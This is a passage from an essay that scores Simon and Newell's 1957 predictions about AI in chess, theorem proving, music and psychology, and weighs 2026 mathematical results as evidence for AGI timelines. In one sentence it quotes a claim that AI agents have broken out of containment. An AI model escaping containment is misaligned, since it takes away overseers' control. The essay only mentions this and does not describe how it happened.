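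Beeson dates the fulfilment of Simon's prediction to the *New York Times* front page that reported this proof. The proof seems to satisfy "discover" and "prove", but "important" is more doubtful. The problem was famous among specialists, but for being hard. Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* lists a few theoretical applications, concerning the size of sets of axioms, and no practical ones.

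That objection is much weaker for the unit distance result. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Paul Erdős found that a suitably scaled grid gives more, about n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. The fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had found arrangements that can. Sawin (2026), in *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem*, then calculated a value for that amount, which OpenAI gives as 0.014.

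Disproving the conjecture also proves a theorem, namely that such arrangements exist. People played a small part. OpenAI tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and Sawin credits one person with using it and two with verifying the answer. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) state that the model generated the mathematics in one shot and that people then improved the exposition with the help of another AI tool.

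Several of these mathematicians commented on the result's importance. Noga Alon believes every specialist in the area had thought about the problem. Thomas Bloom had put it on a list of the ten best Erdős problems a month earlier, and had not expected AI to solve one of them so soon. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation". In the 1950s, by contrast, the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected a paper on which Simon and Newell had named the Logic Theorist as co-author.

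Their praise had limits. Gowers misheard the news at first and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening adjusting his view of the world, then was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. He could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky, though he did not claim that this had happened here. Bloom noted that the result did not introduce the new geometric tools that a proof would probably have needed. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

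Those reservations are about depth, and a result can be important without being deep in every respect. A reader who insists on a proof must choose a later result, but any date in the rest of 2026 also gives a ratio of 6.9. If a hard problem with few applications was important enough, the milestone was met in 1996 and the ratio is 3.9; otherwise, it was met in 2026 and the ratio is 6.9.

### Music that critics value

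The Illinois computer's music had already interested a judge whom Simon trusted. If one such judge were enough, the third prediction would have been true when Simon made it. He evidently meant something harder, since the prediction requires "critics", in the plural, to find "considerable" value in the music.

Beeson scores it more generously. He misquotes Simon's standard as "aesthetically satisfying" music and says computers met it long before they met the standards for chess and mathematics. He then describes a more impressive achievement, music by David Cope's programs that he says "cannot be distinguished, even by professors of music", from that of Mozart, Beethoven and Bach. He groups this with the chess and Robbins results as goals that took about forty years, which implies a ratio of up to 4.

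Beeson makes this strong claim in a single sentence, without describing a listening test. If it is true, there is a decent argument that critics accept the music as having considerable value. When a critic admires a chorale by Bach and cannot tell it from one by a program, whatever the critic heard and admired in the first is also in the second. The reply is that critics judge more than what they hear. A student who imitates Bach perfectly earns a good mark but no place in the repertoire, because Bach had already invented the style. On this view, a blind test measures the wrong thing for a prediction about the music's value, because it shows only whether listeners can tell where a piece came from.

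The same difficulty affects the AI-generated songs of 2025 and 2026, which anyone can now produce from a written description. Some listeners mistake them for human work, which shows that the imitation is good, and some play them often, which shows that they are popular. Critics could still ignore a song that is both convincing and popular, as they ignore much popular music by people.

Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would "write" the music. Someone who has a program generate a hundred pieces and publishes the best has done some of the composer's work, much as Appel and Haken did most of the mathematician's work in proving the four-colour theorem. On a strict reading, whether the computer wrote the music depends partly on how many pieces were discarded.

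By a lenient standard, the music milestone was met too early for the prediction to count as a forecast. A date in the 1990s is plausible but rests on thin evidence, and there is no agreed date for original work that critics esteem. A ratio of up to 4 is the most reasonable single entry for music, though it is much less certain than the same figure for chess.

### Theories in psychology

The fourth prediction also covers "qualitative statements" about programs, which makes it far easier to satisfy. For example, a theory that people hold a few items in a short-term store and search them one at a time could pass as a description of a program, even though it isn't one itself.

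Even with that help, the prediction failed at its deadline. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found few papers on computer simulation from the 1960s in the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder, George Miller, was an early supporter of the new psychology. As late as 1969, the centre had a computer but ran no simulations of thinking on it. In 1965–66 the computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of which went to debugging and maintenance. Simon could not convert his own department either. He recalled that most of the younger psychologists he tried to recruit felt pushed, and "stuck as close to classical Behaviorism as they dared".

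This changed when personal computers reached psychology laboratories in the late 1970s. Simon estimated that the number of researchers in information-processing psychology at his university had doubled or tripled between about 1973 and 1979. Gigerenzer and Goldstein write that after that, psychologists widely accepted that thinking is computation. On the lenient reading, the prediction may have come true in the 1980s, after two or three times as long as Simon said it would take.

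This evidence is about the study of cognition, though, and Simon said "most theories in psychology". Psychology also includes theories of personality, mental illness, child development and group behavior, and many of them are verbal accounts of causes that nobody has put into a program. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give a history and don't count theories. Scoring the prediction properly would require sampling theories from the journals and classifying each one, with a rule for when a verbal theory is "about" a program. Under a strict rule, the share is very probably still below half.

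Simon does not seem to have thought that this prediction had come true. Gobet recalls in an obituary, *Herbert A. Simon (1916-2001)*, that Simon was disappointed in his last years to see information-processing psychology losing ground, first to connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units, and then to neuroscience. A lenient scorer could still give him credit for connectionism, since its theories also run as programs, though not the sort he had in mind.

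Recent language models don't change this conclusion. Researchers can now train a model on the results of psychology experiments and use it to predict what people will choose in new ones. Such a model is a computer program, and it may predict behaviour better than competing theories, but whether it is a theory depends on whether a theory must explain as well as predict. Even if it is one, the prediction was about the form that most theories take, and thousands of theories would still be verbal if ten such programs were very successful.

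### An error of timing, mostly

According to Gobet, Simon said of the chess prediction that thirty years instead of ten is a rather small error factor. That partly explains why he told Rapaport in 1998 that the predictions had been a success. Thirty years was actually the overrun, and the whole wait was almost forty, but it was reasonable for Simon to ask whether he had the right order of magnitude.

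Whether a factor of 4 is small depends on what the forecast is for. An operations researcher who was 35 at the Pittsburgh banquet would have been 74 when a computer beat the world champion, so the prediction was useless for planning a career. It was rather good for deciding whether a computer champion was possible at all. That was still worth knowing in 1997, when the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who commented on the match for the public, expected Kasparov to win quite easily.

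On the readings that best fit Simon's words, he and Newell were right about what computers would do in chess and mathematics, and probably in music. But these milestones took about 4 times as long as they predicted, or nearly 7 times for the theorem if it has to be as important as the unit distance result. Two of the four predictions came true on time if all are read leniently, and at most one has come true if all are read strictly.

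The psychology prediction depended on how psychologists would choose to write their theories, whereas the other three depended mainly on what computers could do, and better computers eventually settled them. More computing power made programs easier to use but could not make psychologists adopt them, so there is no particular reason to expect that the psychology prediction will still come true if we wait a little longer.

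## Does it matter that machines went far past the milestones once they reached them?

Chess programs kept improving after 1997, and the theorems AI proved in 2026 were much bigger results than its solution of the Robbins problem. People who expect AGI soon can therefore reply that, although the milestones came late, machines far surpassed the best people soon after matching them. AGI, they can add, might also seem distant until shortly before it arrives, and then surpass us by just as much.

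The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago even his most conservative colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and AIs solved major mathematical problems, even the million-dollar Millennium Problems. He thinks those signs have now appeared. He has no patience with people who respond to each one by denying that they ever doubted it would come and then naming another sign.

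### Chess: 800 to 3558

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress, dates the first complete chess program to 1957, the year of Simon's talk, and rates it at about 800, the level of a human beginner. It dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and the highest rating any human had achieved was Kasparov's 2851. It does not use Deep Blue's earlier victory because winning one match does not prove that a player is stronger overall.

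The table adds the ratings of MacHack and Hitech. The date for master level is an estimate, based on when Berliner's trend of 45 points a year crosses 2200, the usual American threshold.

| Level | Rating | Year | Years since 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | about 800 | 1957 | 0 |
| Ordinary club player (MacHack) | about 1440 | 1967 | 10 |
| Master | 2200 | about 1984 | 27 |
| Senior master (Hitech) | 2405 | 1988 | 31 |
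| Beats the world champion in a match | uncertain | 1997 | 40 |
| Higher rating than any human | 2902 | 2006 | 49 |
| Best program of July 2020 | 3558 | 2020 | 63 |

The highest human chess rating on record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014. A player of that strength could expect to score about one point in fifty games against the best program of 2020. This estimate is rough because people and computers have separate rating lists.

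Human competition ended somewhere between the last two rows. Suppose it ended when programs led Carlsen's record rating by 400 points, a ten-to-one advantage. A straight line from 2902 to 3558 puts that at about 2014, 17 years after Deep Blue's match. The wait before the match was 40 years, so the second step was shorter, but not sudden. Hardware explains part of the 17 years. Deep Blue was a purpose-built supercomputer, and programs on ordinary PC processors passed human level only by 2005, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*.

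Chess programs improved at about the same rate before and after they overtook people. They gained about 43 rating points a year from 1957 to 2006, and about 47 a year from then until 2020. Going 400 points past Carlsen looks quick mainly because it is only a fifth of the nearly 2,100 points between a beginner and him.

Other skills took very different lengths of time. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) estimates that computers took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level, reaching the latter in 2017. AI Impacts found that computers took only three years to get from an untrained person's level to a trained person's level at classifying photographs. No single crossing time applies to every skill, so we can't assume one for AGI.

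### Mathematics: July 2025 to November 2026

In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls that summer the tipping point but notes that olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers.

FrontierMath, a test run by the research organisation Epoch AI, is much harder. Expert mathematicians wrote its problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. When Tier 4, the hardest part, opened in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro then got 13%, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports, and a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, got 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or about 40 of the 41 problems that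 Epoch keeps private, up from 83.0% for its predecessor.

The early and late scores are not quite comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the tier's 50 problems and removed 7. If every error had caused a right answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 62% on the old version, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would be equivalent to about 60% on the new one. But the first score would rise only from 5% to about 8%, so most of the increase was real.

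OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and has access to more than half of the original Tier 4 problems, which could give its models an advantage. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 did better on the problems OpenAI could not see (55%) than on those it could (25%). The difference could be chance because there were so few problems, but it is no sign of cheating.

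Somebody already knows the answers to all these problems. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, admits that he had expected a larger gap between solving such problems and having new insights. But AI systems were settling well-known open problems before Tier 4 was saturated. The unit distance result came in May, and in October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer examined them within days in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so the kind of luck that Gowers imagined in the unit distance case cannot explain most of them.

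One paper in that release concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how far the number of primes below x can stray from a standard estimate. The zeros that matter all have real parts between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that every one of these real parts is 1/2. The October paper proved that none is above 7/8. This limits the error in the estimate to roughly x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly x^(1/2). For primes below 10^24, those limits are about 10^21 and 10^12, if we ignore smaller factors.

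Less than seven weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had a full proof of the hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on the code and confirmed the proof the next day.

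A wider count suggests that these were not isolated successes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

It is harder to measure how far AI has surpassed the best people in mathematics than in chess, because there is no rating for proving theorems. No person has ever solved important problems at this rate. But according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Williams also reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had drafted a 900-page proof of the hypothesis without AI, which mathematicians are still reading. If that proof is correct, a person working alone reached the same result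 at about the same time.

### The wait and the overshoot

These results refute the claim that computers would never do such things. Any of the sceptics Aaronson remembers who promised to reconsider when an AI solved a Millennium Problem should now do so, or explain why the promise was a mistake.

A timeline, however, is a forecast of how long AGI will take to arrive, and the overshoot comes afterwards. Fast progress beyond a milestone is therefore no reason to expect the milestone itself soon. In chess, the wait lasted 40 years and the overshoot about 17 years. Deep Blue's victory would have come on the same date if the overshoot had taken two years or fifty.

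How far machines went past the milestones bears on how much time people would have between AGI and systems far more capable than themselves. If general ability improves the way mathematical ability did, they might have a year or two. That possibility is a good reason to prepare before AGI arrives, whenever that is, but it does not make AGI more likely to arrive by 2031.

The speed of progress can still help a forecaster predict the date if they know how much progress remains. Berliner knew this for chess in 1988, but Simon and Newell did not in 1957. A forecaster of AGI in 2026 is somewhere in between, because there are plenty of test scores but no agreed scale for measuring how far away AGI is.

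In mathematics, too, how fast progress looks depends on the starting date. The Logic Theorist was proving theorems before Simon's talk, so the Riemann proof took about seventy years if we count from then. Leech and colleagues start from language models, and point out that only five years ago every AI system struggled with simple word problems from primary school. The earlier date is right for someone who thinks AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, because most of those seventy years passed before anyone found a method that worked. Someone who thinks present methods are enough would do better to use the later date. Both can accept that recent progress was fast, so its speed can't settle which of them is right.

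### The problems that AI did not solve

A list of spectacular successes can mislead because someone who goes looking for successes will find them. Scott Alexander made the same point about the coffee story. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, cites a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao observed that people announce AI's successes in mathematics and not its failures. Nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing about the failures too.

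Adamczewski and Bloom therefore set the problems in advance. Bloom picked 68 of Erdős's open problems for their interest and difficulty, and five AI models tried them all with no human help and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other four models solved none.

The 372 problems in OpenAI's October release came from about 4,000 that the model had tried, or 9%. Counting only full solutions, the figure is about 6%. AI systems succeed far more often on problems with fairly short solutions. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, used ten problems whose known solutions were at most 12 pages long. GPT-6 Astra solved seven without human input, and an academic team's system built around an OpenAI model solved nine.

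AI in late 2026 still fails on most of the hard problems that people give it. This is a weaker objection to the claim that AI is superhuman at mathematics than it sounds, because mathematicians fail on most of these problems too. A person who had solved 6% of 4,000 major open problems would have no equal in the history of mathematics. The low success rates are a better objection to the claim that mathematics is finished, but few people believe that.

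The choice of milestones introduces a larger selection bias. AI Impacts can measure how long machines took to cross the range of human ability only for skills where they have finished crossing it. Suppose that computers reached beginner level at ten skills in 1990, and that these skills take 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 years to become superhuman. By 2026 only the three fastest have finished, with an average of 20 years, while the average for all ten is 55. Simon and Newell avoided this bias by drawing up their list in advance. On that list, machines arrived late and then went far past the milestone in chess and theorems, but not in psychology, and in music only on a generous reading.

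The Riemann hypothesis is partly exempt from this criticism, because people had singled it out before it was solved. Williams notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in a 2014 book as the task a dangerously capable AI might receive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of such systems, called it the result that people had named "in advance, as the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". This shows that it wasn't chosen in hindsight, but does not establish that a system able to prove it must be close to AGI.

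### A chess machine and a general-purpose model

Deep Blue could only play chess. Chess programs are now rated some 700 points above Kasparov, and none of that progress has helped computers draft contracts. A sceptic can fairly argue that superhuman chess was never a step towards AGI and that superhuman mathematics may not be one either.

This objection weakens the sceptic's own argument. If chess has so little to do with general ability, the forty years it took are not evidence of how hard AGI is. The missed deadline would still be evidence that pioneers misjudge dates, but the sceptic could no longer use it to argue that progress in AI itself always turns out to be slow.

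The other side can reply that the theorems of 2026 came largely from general-purpose models. In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems. It said they came from an internal version of Astra, its next major model, for about $2,000 worth of computing, in a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. OpenAI now sells Astra for filling in online forms, updating customer records, making slides and writing software. According to Leech and colleagues, most of the October results each took about three hours of the computing that ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscribers use, although the Riemann paper in that release needed something beyond the standard procedure.

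Astra also does well on ARC-AGI-3, a test that is meant to measure general learning and that no chess program could have attempted. The test puts a model in unfamiliar environments and measures how efficiently it learns to solve them. Astra scored 99.9%, and on 96% of the levels it needed fewer actions than the human baseline.

A general-purpose model can still be better at some tasks than others, however. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, with separate versions for mathematics and software. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software was behind a Claude model's 167. On another general index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61.2, barely above its predecessor's 60.9. Yet on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional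 work, the score rose from 18.1% to 41.4%. So the gain in mathematics came with large gains at some kinds of ordinary work and almost none at others.

Williams suggests that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. One reason to take this seriously is that a developer can have a model try a million proofs and reward the ones a computer verifies, but can't test wedding plans at that scale.

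This unevenness matters under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which covers *every* mainly non-physical occupation. AGI arrives only when AI can do the last of these occupations, and mathematics was among the first. If a model is superhuman in 19 fields out of 20 but needs another ten years for the twentieth, AGI is ten years away, however far the model surpasses people in the other 19. On this view, the theorems should raise the probability of AGI within five years only to the extent that progress in mathematics is correlated with progress in the slowest fields.

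Early success at mathematics could bring the last field closer, because improving an AI model is partly mathematics and code. Williams thinks the Riemann proof resembles that kind of work. If models can take over much of AI research, they may find methods for the fields where they are still weak, and the AI Futures Project expects AGI to arrive by this route. Unlike Deep Blue, today's models can help to build their successors, and METR's estimate that AI caused most of a recent doubling in Anthropic's pace is some evidence that they already do.

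## Why were the milestones late, and do the causes still apply?

A past failure predicts a new one only to the extent that the same causes still apply. A builder who was late because he had too few workers may be on time after hiring more, but one who never allows time to fix bad plumbing will probably be late again.

People usually blame the missed 1967 deadlines on four things: slow computers, methods that worked only on small problems, a mistaken belief that chess would explain intelligence in general, and a lack of money and researchers. Some of these explain much more of the delay than others, and some have gone away more completely.

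### Slow computers

One of the first complete chess programs, by Alex Bernstein of IBM, appears in the Educational Testing Service's short film *Alex Bernstein plays computer chess on the IBM 704* (1958). The program examined 2,800 positions in eight minutes, or about 5.8 a second. IBM gives Deep Blue's speed as 200 million positions a second, which is about 34 million times as fast, or 25 doublings.

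Moravec (1998) estimates in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that computers doubled in capacity about every two years after the war. At that rate, capacity would double five times in ten years, enough to take Bernstein's program to about 190 positions a second. To reach Deep Blue's speed by the deadline, computers would have had to double in capacity every five months.

Ordinary PCs later played as well as Deep Blue with less speed, so beating a champion did not require all of Deep Blue's speed. After it lost its 1996 match, its engineers at IBM decided that it already searched well enough. They still increased the number of chess chips from 216 to 480, but spent most of their time on how the machine judged a position. Yet even if better ideas had replaced half of the 25 doublings, the other half would have taken 25 years at the postwar pace. Slow hardware alone can explain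 why no computer was champion in 1967.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, thought a lack of computing power explained most of AI's slow progress. He wrote that general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS (million instructions per second). In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day. Later there were more research groups with less money each, and as computers improved, the groups bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Moravec (1998) calls this pattern dilution in *The big freeze*. By 1990 a 1-MIPS personal computer cost only $1,000 and groups had no reason to buy anything cheaper, so the power per program began to rise. It reached about 500 MIPS by 1998.

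This freeze explains the delay in the theorem better than the delay in chess. The computer that solved the Robbins problem in 1996 ran at about 50 MIPS, so its eight-day search would have taken more than a year on the machines AI researchers had used for the previous three decades. Computer companies wanted publicity and lent chess programmers their best machines, so chess escaped the freeze but was still late.

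Moravec also estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match a person. The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second (1,000 MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion instructions a second (100 million MIPS). He expected home computers to reach that before 2030.

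A graphics card for a home computer can now do on the order of 100 trillion simple calculations a second. These are simpler than Moravec's instructions, so the comparison is rough, but his hardware forecast was about right. His earlier forecast was wrong. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) estimated that the computers of the time were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow, and thought that engineers could close the gap in ten years. Ten years later, AI programs were still running at about 1 MIPS. He had considered what engineers could build, but not whether laboratories would buy it.

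The shortage of computing power that delayed chess has therefore mostly gone, though nobody can be sure how much AGI needs. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate for the brain is ten times Moravec's. Both figures are for running a mind, and training one takes far more. Moravec foresaw this too, and expected large computers "at the factory" to do the learning and cheaper machines to run copies of the result, which is roughly how AI companies work today. If training an AGI by present methods takes a thousand times more computing than the largest models use now, hardware will again be the main reason for a delay.

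### Small problems and large ones

People can mistake a program that solves a small version of a problem for the first step towards solving the full version. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this the *first-step fallacy*. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* repeats the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's comparison of this mistake to claiming that a monkey climbing a tree is making progress towards the moon.

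For chess, we can calculate how far early progress was from the goal. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) notes that a player typically has about 30 legal moves. One move by each side therefore leads to 30 × 30 = 900 positions, which he rounds to 1,000, and every further pair of moves multiplies the number by 1,000. The last column of the table assumes a computer that examines a million positions a second, a speed he called very optimistic.

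| Moves ahead for each side | Positions | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | a thousandth of a second |
| 2 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 3 | 1 billion | 17 minutes |
| 4 | 1 trillion | 12 days |
| 5 | 10^15 | 32 years |
| 6 | 10^18 | 32,000 years |

A complete game of 40 moves has about 10^120 variations.

Bernstein dealt with this by making his program ignore most moves. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, it considered only the seven most plausible moves at each turn and looked two moves ahead for each side. That gives 7 + 49 + 343 + 2,401 = 2,800 positions, the same number as in the film. Looking one move further for each side would have meant examining 137,256 positions and taken six and a half hours per move instead of eight minutes. The program also discarded about 23 of every 30 moves without examining them. Shannon had warned that some of the strongest moves, such as sacrificing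 a piece, look bad at first sight.

In three minutes, Deep Blue looked about six moves ahead for each side, and further in critical lines. There would have been about 10^18 positions to examine in a full search to that depth. At its average speed in the 1997 match, 126 million positions a second, Deep Blue had time for about 23 billion, or roughly one in 50 million. It could safely skip the rest because it used alpha-beta search, which drops a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than another one already available, without looking at the opponent's other replies. So Deep Blue needed an efficient way of searching as well as 25 doublings of speed. Someone who saw Bernstein's program play passable amateur chess in 1957 could easily have underestimated both.

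In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed to the exponential growth of the search tree and to early successes followed by unexpected difficulties. Muehlhauser (2016) judged his critique largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, so the delay was partly foreseeable.

Machine translation had run into the same trouble. Researchers quickly built mechanical dictionaries and thought they would soon have a working translator. Bar-Hillel, who reviewed their work, concluded that they had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and that the few left were very hard. Five American government agencies spent about $16 million on the research over ten years.

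AI systems no longer work only on toy problems, since a model that settles an open question in geometry has solved a real one. The extrapolation that matters in 2026 is from tasks that take a few hours to jobs that take months. Hamel and Zanini's objection that mistakes accumulate applies here, because an agent must cut its error rate per step to about a tenth to have the same chance of success over ten times as many steps.

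That is a demanding requirement, but a much milder one than chess programmers faced. An agent needs half the error rate to complete a task twice as long, whereas a chess program needs a million times as much computation to look four moves ahead instead of two. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes can make more of them and still complete the task.

The results in mathematics are less reassuring. GPT-6 Astra solved most of First Proof's problems, which have short solutions, but hardly any of the Erdős problems that Bloom chose. Bar-Hillel described a similar pattern in machine translation, where many problems had been solved but the hardest remained. Anyone who concludes from the number of solved problems that the rest will soon be solved is making the same mistake as the translation researchers, unless they can explain why the remaining problems are of the same kind as the solved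 ones.

### What chess was supposed to teach

Many early researchers thought that chess would teach them how intelligence works. In a history of the period quoted by Muehlhauser, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recall a faith that anyone who understood the essence of great chess would also understand "the core of human intellectual behavior". Shannon hoped that chess would act as a "wedge" for other problems, including translating, routing telephone calls and orchestrating melodies.

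This belief explains Simon's "visible future" better than it explains his date for the chess champion. If great chess relied on the same principles as all other thought, a champion in 1967 would have meant that general intelligence was close. But being wrong about what a champion would prove does not by itself explain why the champion arrived late.

A preference for programs that imitated human thought may have delayed the milestones. Simon and Newell's Logic Theorist used human-like rules of thumb to prove 38 of 52 theorems from a logic textbook. Dreyfus reports that a program by the logician Hao Wang, which used no such rules, proved all 52 in less than five minutes. Shannon had already advised against designing a chess program "in our own image", because computers are fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns. Simon (1995), in *Artificial intelligence*, still favoured human methods,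 which he contrasted with "brute force disciplined by mathematics" and called essential for problems that nobody can state precisely.

Researchers learned little from Deep Blue about subjects other than chess. Its chip generated moves using an eight-by-eight array of circuits, laid out like a chessboard. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, accepted that chess was useful to study, as fruit flies are in genetics, but added that it requires "certain intellectual mechanisms and not others" (quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*).

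Few people now expect a single game to reveal the principles of intelligence, but some hold a modern version of that belief, that a model trained on mathematics and code learns to reason in a way that carries over to everything else. Developers can give a model far more practice in those two fields than in most others. Whether AGI is near therefore depends a good deal on how much this practice *transfers*, meaning how much it improves the model's work on tasks it has not practised.

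Astra's range, from open problems to office work, and its nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that skills learned on some tasks can transfer to others. The early researchers had no comparable evidence, since their chess programs could not play checkers or keep accounts.

But a model can also be good at many things because its developers trained it on many things. Its skill at filling in forms may come from practice with forms rather than from mathematics. Astra's score on one general index barely moved while its mathematics improved, which is hard to explain if mathematical reasoning carries over to everything. If transfer is strong, a better general model improves in every remaining field at once, whereas if it is weak, someone has to collect data and design training for each field separately, and the fields where nobody can easily tell good work from bad will take longest.

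Developers could run a decisive test by removing one profession's specialised material from the training data, improving the model at everything else, and seeing whether it also got better at that profession. The usual benchmarks cannot settle the question, because outsiders seldom know what a model has been trained on.

### Money and people

Lack of money is the weakest of the four explanations for the missed deadline, because the best-known cuts came too late. The American government stopped funding machine translation after a critical report in 1966. Britain ended support for AI research at all but two universities after a report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, and the Pentagon's research agency reduced its own spending around the same time. All of this comes from the histories Muehlhauser collected. Cuts in 1973 cannot have caused a failure in 1967, and were partly a result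 of such failures.

They could have lengthened the thirty years that followed, but historians disagree about how scarce funding was in those years. Nils Nilsson, for one, calls the decade from 1975 to 1985 a boom because of the money for practical applications. Chess did not need much money in any case. Students at Carnegie Mellon University built Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, which usually ran on two processors and examined about 700,000 positions a second. In 1988 it became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament.

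The field was small. A poll that Donald Michie reported in the early 1970s had 67 respondents, who were British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Grace and colleagues had 2,778 respondents in 2023. Neither figure is a count of everyone in the field, but AI research plainly employs far more people now. More people could have tried more ideas in the 1960s, but they could not have made computers a million times faster by 1967.

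In 2026 money is plentiful enough for OpenAI to try a model on thousands of open problems in mathematics. But a shortage could return. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* describes a cycle in which apparent breakthroughs attract investment, then progress stalls and investors leave. The AI researcher Drew McDermott warned of such an "AI winter" in 1984, when funding was growing fast, and one began about five years later.

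Short timelines are more vulnerable to this than they may seem, because part of the recent growth in computing power comes from growth in spending. If a company spent $1 billion on training a model and quadrupled that amount each year, it would need about $1 trillion after five years. Growth that fast has to slow within the period a short timeline covers, even if investors stay enthusiastic. A forecast that extends the growth in computing power therefore depends on chips and methods improving quickly enough to make up the difference, or on AGI arriving first.

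### Mitchell's four fallacies in 2026

Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) traces the field's repeated overconfidence to four mistaken assumptions. It is a good account of how people went wrong in the past, and because she wrote it before the present generation of AI systems existed, we can now test it against them.

She first criticises the assumption that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, which is the first-step fallacy again. Her examples include Deep Blue, which one magazine recalled as the first step of an AI revolution, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which somebody called a step towards general intelligence. Deep Blue led to no comparable success outside chess, but OpenAI's later models, which grew out of the same approach as GPT-3, now do office work and research mathematics. Some systems described as first steps do lead further,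 and in 2021 a sceptic had no sure way of telling which ones would. Her warning still applies to the question of whether the approach behind GPT-3 leads all the way to AGI.

Tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and the reverse, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. Assuming otherwise is another mistake. Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape slowly covered by rising water, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and physical coordination and social interaction on the peaks. This order has held up fairly well. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis when robots still couldn't do most housework.

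But the water has also reached places that Mitchell thought were high. Her list of things that people do without effort and machines find hardest includes carrying on a conversation, which language models now do fluently. She opened her paper with the failure of self-driving cars to arrive by 2020, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, some years late. The paradox is still a strong reason for a later date if AGI must do physical work, as in the survey by Grace and colleagues. It is a weaker one under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which leaves physical tasks out. (Moravec himself expected the water to cover the peaks within half a century of 1998.)

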